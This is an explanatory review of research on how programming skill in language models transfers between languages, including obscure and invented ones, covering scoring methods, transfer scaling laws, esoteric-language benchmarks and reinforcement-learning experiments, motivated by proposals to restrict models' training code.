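# How Readily Coding Skill Transfers from Obscure or Invented Programming Languages to Mainstream Ones

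## What transfer between programming languages means

Language models learn to program by training on large collections of code, most of it in a few widely used languages such as Python, Java, C and JavaScript. Transfer between programming languages is the improvement on tasks in one language (the target language) that comes from training in another (the source language). For example, if training on Java makes a model better at writing Go, skill has transferred from Java to Go.

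Suppose that all the code in a model's training data were in an obscure language, or one invented for the purpose, but the model still trained on ordinary English, including explanations of what a loop or a list is. How well would the model program in Python, and what would it take to catch up with a model that had learned from Python all along? This matters in practice because some proposals for safer AI would restrict the code that models train on.

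### One task in two notations

Take a small task: add up the even numbers in a list. A Python function for it looks like this.

```
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Here is the same task in a made-up stack notation. A stack is a pile of values that a program works on only from the top.

```
0 [ dup 2 mod { + | drop } ]
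```

The program first puts 0 on the stack. The square brackets then put each number in the list on top of the stack in turn and run the code inside them. `dup` copies the top value, and `2 mod` replaces the copy with its remainder on division by 2. The curly braces remove the remainder and, if it was 0, run `+`, which adds the number to the total underneath. Otherwise they run `drop`, which discards the number. For the list 3, 4, 10, the stack holds 0 after the first number, 4 after the second and 14 at the end.

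Both programs use the same algorithm, which goes through the list, tests each number, and keeps a running total. Both have a loop and state, which is the set of values that a program keeps and changes as it runs. Python gives the total a name, while the stack notation identifies it only by its position.

The syntax has almost nothing in common. Python also has many ready-made functions, so an experienced Python programmer would skip the explicit loop and write `sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)`. Runtime behaviour differs too. The remainder of -3 on division by 2 is 1 in Python but -1 in C and JavaScript, so testing for odd numbers with `n % 2 == 1` works on negative numbers in Python and fails in the other two. Nobody could work that out from the algorithm. Each language also has its own tools (package installers, debuggers, test runners) and conventions for names, layout and documentation,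 and much of what a working programmer knows is language-specific knowledge of this kind.

Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, similarly distinguished two kinds of programmers' knowledge. Semantic knowledge is largely independent of any one language, while syntactic knowledge is detailed, arbitrary and easy to forget. Their examples of semantic knowledge include what an assignment statement does, how to sum the contents of an array, and strategies such as binary search. They argued that a second language is easy to learn when it uses familiar concepts, because only the syntax is new, but that a language with radically different concepts, such as Lisp, may be as hard to learn as a first language or harder.

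Later studies of people fit this picture. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University studied Lisp, Prolog and Pascal and found that coding skill stayed tied to the notation in which people had learned it. Planning and knowledge of algorithms carried over, but mainly among experienced programmers. Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (1992), in *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language*, watched people who knew some Pascal learn another language. Differences in how the two languages arrange the steps of a common task predicted where they got stuck. When the new language was very different from Pascal, building a plan from scratch tended to work better than recalling an old one. Students may be a poor guide to models, which train on far more code than any person reads, but these studies give a reason to expect that some parts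 of the skill will transfer and others will not.

### Training and scoring

*Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages usually used to train a coding model. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text and code to predict each token (a word, word fragment or symbol) from the ones before it. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives the aim as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole corpus, where x_t is the token at position t. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with good answers.

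In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, a checker runs it against tests, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs that pass. A limit on training code could apply at any one of these stages, but in the imagined case it applies to all of them.

Researchers also use tests to score the programs a model writes. Earlier work often scored them by how closely their text matched a reference solution, which is a poor method because many different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that wrong programs often looked more like the reference than correct ones did. The paper instead introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

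Running code also lets us compare skill across languages. A problem written in plain English, with tests that each give an input and its expected output, can work for any language that has an interpreter or compiler. *Agnostics* (2025) converts existing problem sets into this form and uses them to train models in Lua, R, Julia, OCaml and Fortran.

The standard score is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of attempts n on each problem, count the correct ones c, and compute

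pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. Say a model writes 10 programs for the even-number task and 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3. There are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten, and 21 of those choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

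The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can change how capable a model appears. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.005 probability of passing, but a hundred independent attempts would include a success about 39% of the time. A model that is weak in its target language may therefore solve a problem through repeated attempts, if good enough tests are available to identify a working program.

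### Three measures of transfer

Zero-shot performance is a model's score in the target language with no training on the task in that language. In the strict sense, the model also gets no manual, no examples and no chance to run code. A test can instead supply a manual and an interpreter, which is closer to how people learn a new language. Relearning effort is the amount of data and compute needed to bring a restricted model up to the level of an unrestricted one in the target language.

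These can give very different impressions of the same model. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024 that has little public code. On 155 problems adapted from HumanEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3% unaided. It solved 40 to 47%, depending on the method, when it could retrieve passages from the documentation, and 63% when it could both browse the documentation and run its code. A much smaller model fine-tuned on Cangjie code solved 35%. That last figure shows the result of one amount of training, but measuring relearning would require knowing how much Cangjie code a model needs to perform as well in Cangjie as it does in, say, Python.

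The gap is wider still for esoteric languages, which are working languages deliberately made strange or hard to write. The best known, Brainfuck, has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 short problems in Brainfuck, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 2.5% of them from the documentation alone. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave the same model a file editor, a persistent workspace, an interpreter and up to three submissions per problem, and it solved 98.8%.

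Some of that leap comes from skill in Python. The strongest models often wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. A score with tools can thus include skill in a familiar language, which would be the obscure language for a model that had never trained on Python.

Researchers also use "zero-shot" to mean different things. Sharma and Chopra's zero-shot prompt includes the language's documentation, so by the definitions above it falls between unaided performance and performance with tools. Wu and colleagues call a test zero-shot when the reinforcement learning used another language, though their models had already been pretrained on code. Testing a model on Python when it had never processed any Python would be zero-shot in a much stricter sense than either.

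Effective data transferred is a useful measure of how much relearning a model avoids. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the extra target-language data that a model of the same size, trained only on the target language, would have needed to do equally well. For example, if a model pretrained on English and fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python matches one trained from scratch on 50 million characters of Python, the effective data transferred is 49 million characters. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and the effective data transferred from earlier training on text was roughly a thousand times that amount. The paper also fits a law that predicts effective data transferred from the size of the model and of the fine-tuning set.

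"Equally well" here means equally good at predicting held-out Python, token by token. A model's predictions and its test results usually improve together, but it can predict most of a program correctly and still make an error in one line that stops the program from running.

### What Turing-completeness settles

Virtually all programming languages can compute the same things, but it doesn't follow that skill in one is skill in all. These languages are Turing-complete, meaning that programs in them can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, with an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Any two Turing-complete languages can compute the same things because a programmer can write an interpreter for either one in the other. As Han and colleagues point out, Brainfuck can express any algorithm that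 Python can, given enough time and memory.

Knowing that a program exists does not help in writing it, so the conclusion does not follow. Han and colleagues gave six models of the time the full rules of Brainfuck and worked examples. The models averaged about 12% on tasks as simple as printing a two-letter word. OpenAI's o1, the best by far, copied a five-character string 95% of the time but sorted a five-element list only 1% of the time. Sharma and Chopra have a better control because they ran the same problems in several languages. The top models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, but the best score in any of five esoteric languages, with any of five prompting methods, was 11.2%.

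Part of the difficulty is that the programs are long. For one of these problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then used a Python script to generate one that passed, which was 24,500 characters long.

Turing equivalence also covers only what a language can compute from its inputs, not what it can do to the machine it runs on. Brainfuck, for example, can read and write characters but has no command for opening a file or a network connection.

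However, Turing-completeness is one obstacle to limiting a model through its training language. A collection of code in an invented language can contain every sorting method and encryption scheme that a Python collection contains, so changing the notation does not by itself remove any algorithm from the data.

### Direction

Transfer from language A to language B can be strong while transfer from B to A is weak. For this reason, Hernandez and colleagues treat the closeness of two datasets as "directed rather than symmetric". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give an example from seven mainstream languages in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained models on 64 billion tokens of a target language plus either a second pass over the same tokens or 64 billion tokens of another language. Adding Python improved prediction of Java and JavaScript. When Python was the target, adding JavaScript, TypeScript,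 C#, Go or Rust gave slightly worse results than a second pass over Python, and only Java gave slightly better results.

That result uses additional Python data as the baseline, so a language that does slightly worse may still be much better than no extra data.

Transfer between human languages is also uneven, though not always in the same direction. *Alignment without Transfer*, a 2026 study of multilingual pretraining, found that transfer into English was negative for all four language pairs and got worse as training went on. Transfer out of English did not follow this pattern. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied worked examples in the prompt instead of pretraining, and found that English was a strong target but one of the weakest sources, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali were among the best sources. Which language benefits evidently depends on how the model learns as well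 as on the language pair.

Most research on transfer between programming languages studies transfer from mainstream languages to obscure ones, because programmers want models to handle rare languages and the training data is in common ones. *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023) is typical. Its models were fine-tuned only on languages with plenty of code, and low-resource languages, those with little, were used only as targets. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (2024), a review that began with more than 27,000 papers, also covers how to make models better at writing such languages. The Cangjie and Brainfuck results above are also about transfer from mainstream languages to obscure ones.

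The imagined model would have to transfer its skills from an obscure language to a mainstream one, and it is risky to infer how well that would work from transfer in the opposite direction. When a model trained mostly on Python fails at Brainfuck, part of the reason is that Brainfuck is very hard to write, even for people. Python is far more forgiving, so the failure may overstate how hard it is to move from Brainfuck to Python. But Python also has many libraries and conventions that a model could not learn from any amount of Brainfuck.

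## Pretraining on one language and learning another

In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues measured how much Python data earlier training saves, a quantity they called effective data transferred. A model trained on an obscure or invented language would also have to transfer to a mainstream one, but their models were pretrained on English and mainstream programming languages. Other studies have pretrained models on artificial formal languages, which are closer to an obscure programming language.

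### How much Python other training is worth

The experiment used three sets of models. One trained only on Python. Another pretrained on English text and then fine-tuned on Python. The last pretrained on an equal mix of English and non-Python code, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++, before fine-tuning on Python. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the effective data transferred:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

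D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. D_F is the number of characters in the Python fine-tuning set. N is the number of model parameters (the values that training adjusts), excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
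| English and non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 100 million parameters fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python (roughly 25,000 lines), (10^6)^0.18 is about 12 and (10^8)^0.38 is about 1,100, so pretraining on English is worth 19,000 × 12 × 1,100, or about 250 million characters of Python. For the mix with code, (10^6)^0.096 is about 3.8, and pretraining is worth about 870 million characters. Including other programming languages in the pretraining data therefore makes pretraining worth about 3.5 times as much Python.

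This advantage shrinks as the model gets more Python. Dividing the second fit by the first cancels the model size and leaves a ratio of about 11 × (D_F)^(−0.084). This ratio is 11 for a single character of Python, 3.5 for a million and 2.9 for ten million. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, Hernandez and colleagues estimate that English alone is worth 370 million characters of Python at the very start, and English with code 4.1 billion. They had guessed that adding code would make more than a tenfold difference, and they call the actual increase modest. The estimate is speculative because it extends the fit to models about a hundred times larger than any they trained and to far smaller amounts of Python.

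Pretraining on other languages greatly reduces the amount of Python a model needs, but a model given little Python still falls far behind one trained on the full dataset. In the worked example, 1 million characters of Python after pretraining are as useful as 870 million without it, but the paper's whole Python dataset had 22 billion, about 25 times as many as 870 million. Pretraining on an obscure language would probably save less. C, Java and JavaScript share many keywords, function names and layout conventions with Python, so a tenfold gain looks like a generous estimate for code in a notation that shares none of them.

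English text from the web contains scraps of Python, which could have inflated the results for English. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If stray Python were the only cause of the models' original performance, the English text would already have had to contain about that much, and the addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5 times instead, and the researchers concluded that most of the transfer came from English. The result also matters to anyone trying to keep a language out of a model, because a little Python mixed into English added around 3.5 times its own size in effective data.

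Pretraining can also hurt performance. With plenty of Python available, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python that a model of that size normally needs. The paper calls this ossification. Larger models may not show it, and better training settings might have prevented it, but the formula should not be applied to full relearning because of it.

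*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers to predict the loss directly. Loss is the average of −log P per token on held-out data, so lower is better. The formula is

loss = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other symbols are fitted constants, with α and β different from those above. As p grows, the term with A vanishes and G stays. It follows that pretraining can multiply the value of the fine-tuning data by at most ((G + A)/G)^(1/β), however much of it there is. With made-up values in which G is a tenth of G + A and β is 0.5, the limit is 100. If this form is right, what matters for an obscure language is how large G is between that language and Python, and a developer could not make up for a large G by adding more obscure code.

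### Two languages in one training run

Later experiments mixed languages from the start of training. Using models of 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues compared adding a second language with making a second pass over the target language's data. All seven languages were mainstream, so the results are evidence about transfer between well-known languages. The table gives the loss for each target language after two passes over its own data, and the change in loss when another language replaced the second pass.

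| Target | Loss, own data twice | Most helpful partner | Least helpful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.346 | Python, 3.8% lower | Go, 1.9% lower |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript, 4.2% lower | Go, 2.8% lower |
| Go | 0.433 | Python, 4.8% lower | JavaScript, 2.7% lower |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python, 4.2% lower | Rust, 1.2% lower |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python, 5.5% lower | Go, 1.3% lower |
| Python | 0.753 | Java, 1.4% lower | Rust, 2.7% higher |
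| Java | 0.903 | C#, 20.6% lower | Python, 6.0% lower |

(The paper's formula for the gain subtracts the two losses in the opposite order from its text, so that an improvement would come out negative. The percentages here are plain changes in loss.)

Java's 20.6% gain from C# stands out. The paper attributes it to the two languages' shared object-oriented style, similar libraries and common design patterns, but there is reason to doubt that this fully explains it. In the paper's single-language runs, Java was about as predictable as Rust and more predictable than Go, TypeScript, JavaScript or Python. The other six languages keep that order in the table, but Java has the highest loss. The Java baseline seems off, and if it is too high, it would exaggerate the gain from every partner language. Adding Java also lowered the loss on C# by only 1.9%, which fits poorly with an explanation based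 on the languages' similarity. Gains of 1 to 5% are a better guide to what a second language usually added.

Python was the most helpful partner for four of the other six languages, but only Java helped Python more than a second pass over the Python data did. With the other five, the loss on Python was between 1% (TypeScript) and 2.7% (Rust) higher than with the second pass. At first sight, these results are discouraging for transfer from other languages to Python.

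But every model in these runs trained on 64 billion tokens of its target language, so the results only show what a second language adds to extensive training in the target. The gains also need careful interpretation, because repeated tokens should teach a model less than new ones. A second language can therefore help more than a second pass over the same target-language code and still be a poor substitute for new code in the target.

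The training data complicate matters further. Yang and colleagues describe a corpus in which programs in Python have translations in the other languages. If the mixed runs drew on matching programs, the partner language mostly showed the model the same algorithms again in another notation. The gains would then come from the change of notation, with little new content behind them. An invented-language corpus that a developer made by translating Python programs would be in much the same position, since it would keep all of their algorithms. (Wu and colleagues use parallel programs in fine-tuning, for a related purpose.)

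A lower loss also doesn't always mean that a model solves more problems. In another experiment in the same paper, models were trained on about a trillion tokens, with programs either shuffled or each joined to its translation. Joining them lowered the loss on translating code. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, it raised the share of Java problems solved from 14.6% to 32.3% but cut the share of Python problems solved from 34.1% to 26.2%. The average over five languages rose only from 32.5% to 33.8%. A 2% change in loss is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can write working Python.

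### Leaving the target language out

An older experiment comes closer to the imagined case because some of its models were trained without any files in the target language. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) trained some models of up to 13 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens of Python, Java or JavaScript alone, and others on all three languages, with 210 billion tokens of each. They then ran the programs the models wrote against tests.

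The models trained only on Java or only on JavaScript solved almost no Python problems, but the Python-only models did well in Java. The three-language models scored about the same in Python as the Python-only ones, so 420 billion tokens of Java and JavaScript had added almost nothing to their Python performance. In JavaScript, however, the large three-language model clearly beat the JavaScript-only one. The three-language model had a higher loss on each language than the model trained only on that language, so this is another case in which lower loss did not mean more working programs.

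Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to code in one language appearing in files of another. Python files often contain JavaScript, for instance when a web project keeps a page's script in a Python string, while Java files contain little Python. On this account, much of the apparent transfer is ordinary learning from embedded code. A developer who wanted to keep Python out of a model therefore could not rely on file extensions. The researchers also checked that each file parsed in its own language, but that check misses JavaScript inside a Python string because the file is still valid Python.

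Their translation tests help show that the Java-only model lacked knowledge of Python itself. When the prompt included a working Python solution, the model's score in Java rose from 20% to 36%, so it could make some use of Python code that it could not write. When the prompt included a Java solution and asked for Python, the model still did poorly, even though it had the algorithm in the language it knew best.

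This is the strongest evidence in the section that restricting training code could reduce a model's ability in other languages, though it has clear limits. The models trained on code and whatever English the files contained, with no general text explaining Python, and they had no manual and could not run anything. Putting three example functions in the prompt raised scores in unfamiliar languages, mainly by reducing syntax and compilation errors, and some failures came from a model continuing in the wrong language. The experiment also did not measure how much Python the Java-only model would have needed to catch up. It may have needed little despite its near-zero unaided performance, as the fits in the previous experiments suggest.

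BigCode, an open research collaboration, trained a 15.5-billion-parameter model called StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens from more than 80 programming languages. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that BigCode accidentally left out Swift, Apple's language for writing apps. StarCoderBase still solved 16.7% of the HumanEval problems in Swift, compared with 17.3% in Ruby, for which it had 6.8 gigabytes of training code, and 30.4% in Python.

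Two things could explain why transfer to Swift worked so much better than transfer from Java to Python. StarCoderBase already knew dozens of languages, including some close to Swift, such as Kotlin and Rust. It had also trained on documentation and discussions of bugs, which probably contained fragments of Swift. Both explanations matter for the imagined model, which would have English text but no languages closely related to Swift. StarCoderBase had also learned many mainstream languages before Swift, and pretraining on a single invented language might help much less.

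BigCode then trained the model on another 35 billion tokens of Python. Swift rose to 22.7% and R from 10.2% to 15.5%, but Ruby fell from 17.3% to 1.2%, and Racket, a dialect of Lisp, from 11.8% to almost nothing. BigCode could only speculate about why some languages improved. A finding by Athiwaratkun and colleagues plausibly explains Ruby's drop. The opening line of a Ruby function looks so much like Python that models sometimes continue in Python. If that happened here, the model may have kept its Ruby skill but written Python by mistake. The effect of extra Python training was also not general. Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) reports that it made the two smaller models slightly better in other languages and a larger one slightly worse.

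### Which languages make good sources

*Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* covers far more language pairs than these studies, with 58 fine-tuned models and 1,808 experiments. It starts from CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model pretrained on eight languages, including Python, Java, JavaScript and C. Each copy was fine-tuned on one task in one source language, then tested on the same task in other languages. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

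| Task | Fine-tuned in the target | Fine-tuned in another language | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two programs solve the same problem | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repairing a damaged program | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Deciding whether a program compiles or loads | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Naming the algorithms that a program uses | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Training in another language recovered most of the benefit. Python's average rose from 0.50 to 0.83 on the first task and from 0.20 to 0.76 on repair. Python still ranked last of the ten targets common to all four tasks, with C++ next to last and Java and Go at the top.

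Fine-tuning in this study mostly transferred knowledge of the task between languages. CodeT5 had already trained on Python, so fine-tuning on Haskell, for example, only had to teach it the task. A model with no Python training would have to learn the language as well. This helps explain the study's surprising result that Kotlin, which CodeT5 had never trained on, was the best source overall. The rankings also make small differences look large. Among the six source languages common to all four tasks, average scores on repair ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81.

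The low-resource sources are more interesting for the imagined model. Programming-contest websites supplied enough labelled examples to use Fortran, Lisp, Nim and even Brainfuck as sources. Brainfuck was the fourth-best of 20 sources for repair in low-resource target languages, scoring 0.77, ahead of Java and C. It was the best source for repairing Bash, the language of the Unix command line. But it came last on deciding whether two programs solve the same problem, scoring 0.55, compared with about 0.5 without fine-tuning.

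The difference probably comes from how the study scored repair. The researchers damaged programs by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens, and scored each repair by how closely its text matched the original. Most of the correct answer was therefore already in the input, and a model could do well by learning to copy the input and make small fixes. A model can learn that from Brainfuck as well as from any other language. To tell whether two programs solve the same problem, a model has to work out what they do, and training on Brainfuck hardly helped with that. These averages are for low-resource target languages. For mainstream targets, the study pools all its source languages, so it gives no separate average for transfer from obscure languages to mainstream ones, which matters most here.

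To find out what makes a good source language, the researchers trained a second model to rank source languages using features of each language pair, such as type systems, shared vocabulary and the difficulty of the problems. Across the four tasks, the most informative features were the overlap in keywords and in names. Whether CodeT5 had already trained on the languages mattered less, and language family alone predicted transfer less well than the full set of features. For recognising algorithms, the difficulty of the problems mattered most. These results don't prove that shared names cause transfer, since languages that share names tend to share much else. But an invented notation with no English-like keywords would score poorly on the features that best predicted a useful source.

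A fifth task, writing programs, used a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and put solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The best predictors of transfer were whether both languages use explicit types and how many literal values, such as numbers and strings, they share. Transfer worked less well than in the other tasks, and Wu and colleagues point out that examples from another language often left the model worse off than no examples. By contrast, three examples in the target language helped models. An example in the wrong language can pull a model towards the wrong syntax, regardless of what it shows about the algorithm.

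Work on human languages also raises doubts about transfer without shared vocabulary. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) pretrained models on English and Arabic with entirely separate sets of tokens. To encourage shared representations, some runs replaced random words with their translations in up to 60% of the documents, excluding those that contained the knowledge being tested. A developer with little aligned data would face the same restriction. The models did not share knowledge between the languages at any level of replacement tried. Knowing a fact from a document is different from having a skill like writing loops, so the result applies only loosely to code. Still, it suggests that a model trained on two notations may not develop shared representations of them.

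If overlap matters, related languages should help each other most. To map those relations, Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, had GPT-4o write 39,900 short programs in 19 languages, covering 21 features such as loops, function returns and inheritance. They turned each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and grouped the languages by distance. Six families came out:

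- C, C++, Java and Swift
- Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin and PHP
- Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript
- Ruby and Raku
- Fortran and Pascal
- Haskell and Scala

Go was the most central language and Haskell the most isolated. Three different embedding models gave very similar groupings.

Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned StarCoderBase on Java or Python and tested it on Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript, so their results show transfer from mainstream languages to ones with less code. Scores rose in all four. Java training improved scores for describing code by 6 to 20% and for code search by 5 to 11% over the original model, and Python training gave similar gains. Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java, and AppleScript gained more from Python. This pattern mostly matches the language families, though Kotlin is not in Java's family.

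The largest gain in describing code, almost 20%, was from Java to Swift, which BigCode had accidentally left out of the pretraining data. This is encouraging for transfer to a language absent from pretraining, but neither test asked the model to write a program. The fine-tuning set was also small, at 1,500 pairs of programs and descriptions, and may have mainly taught the model what a good description looks like. Fine-tuning on either Java or Python could help with that, which could be why Haskell also improved, although it is distant from both.

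A wider choice of source languages does not necessarily help. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) trained models to predict a numerical property of a program from its text, using one, two, four or six main languages while keeping the total at 482,000 examples. Adding languages did not clearly improve predictions for languages absent from training, such as JavaScript, Kotlin and PHP. The paper suggests that models may learn more from varied problems in one language than from the same problems in several. If so, confining a restricted model's training code to one notation would do little to reduce its general skill, provided the programs are varied enough. This is an easy test of transfer, though, because the models started from an encoder that already represented many programming languages well, and they only had to predict a number.

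## Reinforcement learning in one language, tests in another

In the most direct test so far, the gains from reinforcement learning mostly did not transfer well between programming languages, at least for one small model. There was reason to expect that they would. Pretraining and fine-tuning teach a model to imitate code, but reinforcement learning rewards it for programs that pass tests, however they are written, so the gains might come more from better problem solving than from knowledge of any one language.

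### Eleven languages, one at a time

In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. During training, each copy wrote in only one of 11 languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, C#, Rust, Lua, Bash, Go, PHP or Ruby. They then tested the copies in Go, PHP and Ruby on problems held out from training.

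Training in the target language raised scores steadily. On the Go tests, for example, the model trained in Go kept improving, while the ten trained in other languages improved little on average. Training in another language sometimes made the model worse. Most of the languages are mainstream, so this is mainly evidence about transfer between well-known languages.

The Instruct model had already been trained on people's preferences between answers, which could have made it less able to generalise. To rule this out, Wu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on general instructions plus code in only the source language, then repeated the experiment. They got much the same result and concluded that the failure is fundamental. That conclusion seems too strong, because both versions come from the same pretrained model. The researchers also note that they tested only 8-billion-parameter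 models that do not reason at length before answering.

The scores were also low. In a related run, a model trained and tested in Python solved about 12% of the problems after 500 steps, with a 95% confidence interval more than two points wide. A model that solves so few contest problems may have little general problem-solving skill to transfer.

The experiment also provides only limited evidence about the imagined model, because Llama already knew the target languages from pretraining. It tests whether an improvement made in one known language carries over to another, and that could fail even if the languages share most of the underlying skill.

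### Missing translations

Reinforcement learning transfers better between human languages. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which covers nine base models and 11 training languages, training in one language often substantially improved performance in others. But some combinations of model and language got much worse at difficult mathematics or at unfamiliar tasks in English. Training directly in the target language still mattered, especially for languages with less data.

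Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why code is different. The first is that programming languages correspond less closely in structure than human languages do. Most words in a human language have counterparts in other languages that people use in similar ways. But a programming language without objects has no keywords for classes, and some languages have a `yield` statement while others have no equivalent. Even shared concepts appear in different places. Java often requires a programmer to write `boolean` when creating a true-or-false variable, but Python does not.

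The other reason is a lack of translations. Text in human languages includes many translations, as well as articles in different languages on the same events and topics, and a model can learn from these which expressions mean the same thing. Code files rarely have a counterpart in another language. A web server in Go and a statistics package in R share little beyond basic operations, so a model could learn both languages well without learning that a loop in one corresponds to a loop in the other.

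This is plausible, but some code does have counterparts in other languages. Contest websites hold many solutions to the same problem in different languages, and Wu, Wang and colleagues use such a collection in a later test. Textbooks and forum answers also explain the same algorithms in several languages. The argument holds only if such material is too rare or too scattered for the model to connect the versions. Wu, Wang and colleagues did not measure how much of it Llama trained on, but they tested the idea by adding translations and checking whether transfer improved.

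### Adding parallel programs

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on parallel programs, which do the same thing in different languages, before reinforcement learning begins.

1. Collect Python solutions to 3,111 problems.
2. Have a language model translate them into other languages, with instructions to preserve the program's behaviour on every possible input and to keep its style and amount of comments. Keep only translations that pass verification.
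3. Fine-tune copies of the model on different mixtures of 142,000 examples. The first mixture has code in the source language only. The second has eight languages, including the parallel programs. The third has the same eight languages without the parallel programs.
4. Train each copy by reinforcement learning in Python or C++ alone, and test it in other languages.

The eight languages exclude Go, PHP and Ruby, which are the targets. The third mixture is an important control because it separates the effect of parallel programs from the effect of having more languages.

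The models fine-tuned on parallel programs transferred best from both source languages. Fine-tuning on eight languages without parallel programs sometimes helped, but less. The ordering was the same when the models had eight attempts per problem instead of one. Fine-tuning on parallel programs also didn't hurt performance in the source language. After 500 steps of training in Python, the model fine-tuned with parallel programs solved 12.4% of Python problems and the one without them solved 12.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

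In some cases, the model trained in Python or C++ even beat one trained by reinforcement learning in the target language. Wu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that models learn better in languages with plenty of data, much as multilingual models often learn better in English. If so, an obscure language may be a worse source for transfer. But the imagined model would have plenty of data in its own language, and it is unclear whether the advantage comes from the amount of data or from the language.

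Developers rarely need this kind of transfer for writing code, since they can run the same tests on programs in the target language. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes contest problems for which the developers chose Python or C++ at random during training. The share of problems that the model solved reliably rose from about 10% to about 70%. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning on tasks in several languages.

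Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore added a second task, code validation, in which the model reads a program and decides whether it solves the problem. The training examples for this task are programs in a particular language, and a rare language may not have enough of them. The researchers trained models on 6,400 submissions in Python or C++ and tested them on equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs. The results were similar to those for writing code, with the most transfer after fine-tuning on parallel programs. The target languages had too little data to train a model for direct comparison, so only the code-writing results show the method outperforming training in the target language.

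The researchers also checked whether the models' internal representations had changed. They took 312 programs that the models had not trained on, translated them into Go, PHP and Ruby, and compared the patterns of activity for each version. Versions of the same program produced the most similar patterns in the models fine-tuned on parallel programs, especially in the middle layers. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because a model could represent two programs similarly without using that similarity when it writes code.

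Wu, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding*, used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model on 2,400 exercises in translating Python and C++ programs into six languages. They rewarded translations that compiled and passed tests. On ordinary programming problems stated in English, the model's average score over eight languages rose from 65.1% to 73.6%. The score reached 76.3% when they also trained the model to recognise equivalent versions of a program in the low-level code that a compiler works with.

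The full method also improved translation into languages absent from the exercises. The share of correct translations rose from 37% to 59% for Python to Go, and from 15% to 28% for Python to Haskell. This supports the idea that matching programs help a model connect languages. However, the experiment has no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems in one language, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on translation. Some starting scores also look oddly low, such as 50% in PHP compared with 83% in JavaScript, so part of the improvement may have come from fixing simple mistakes in particular languages.

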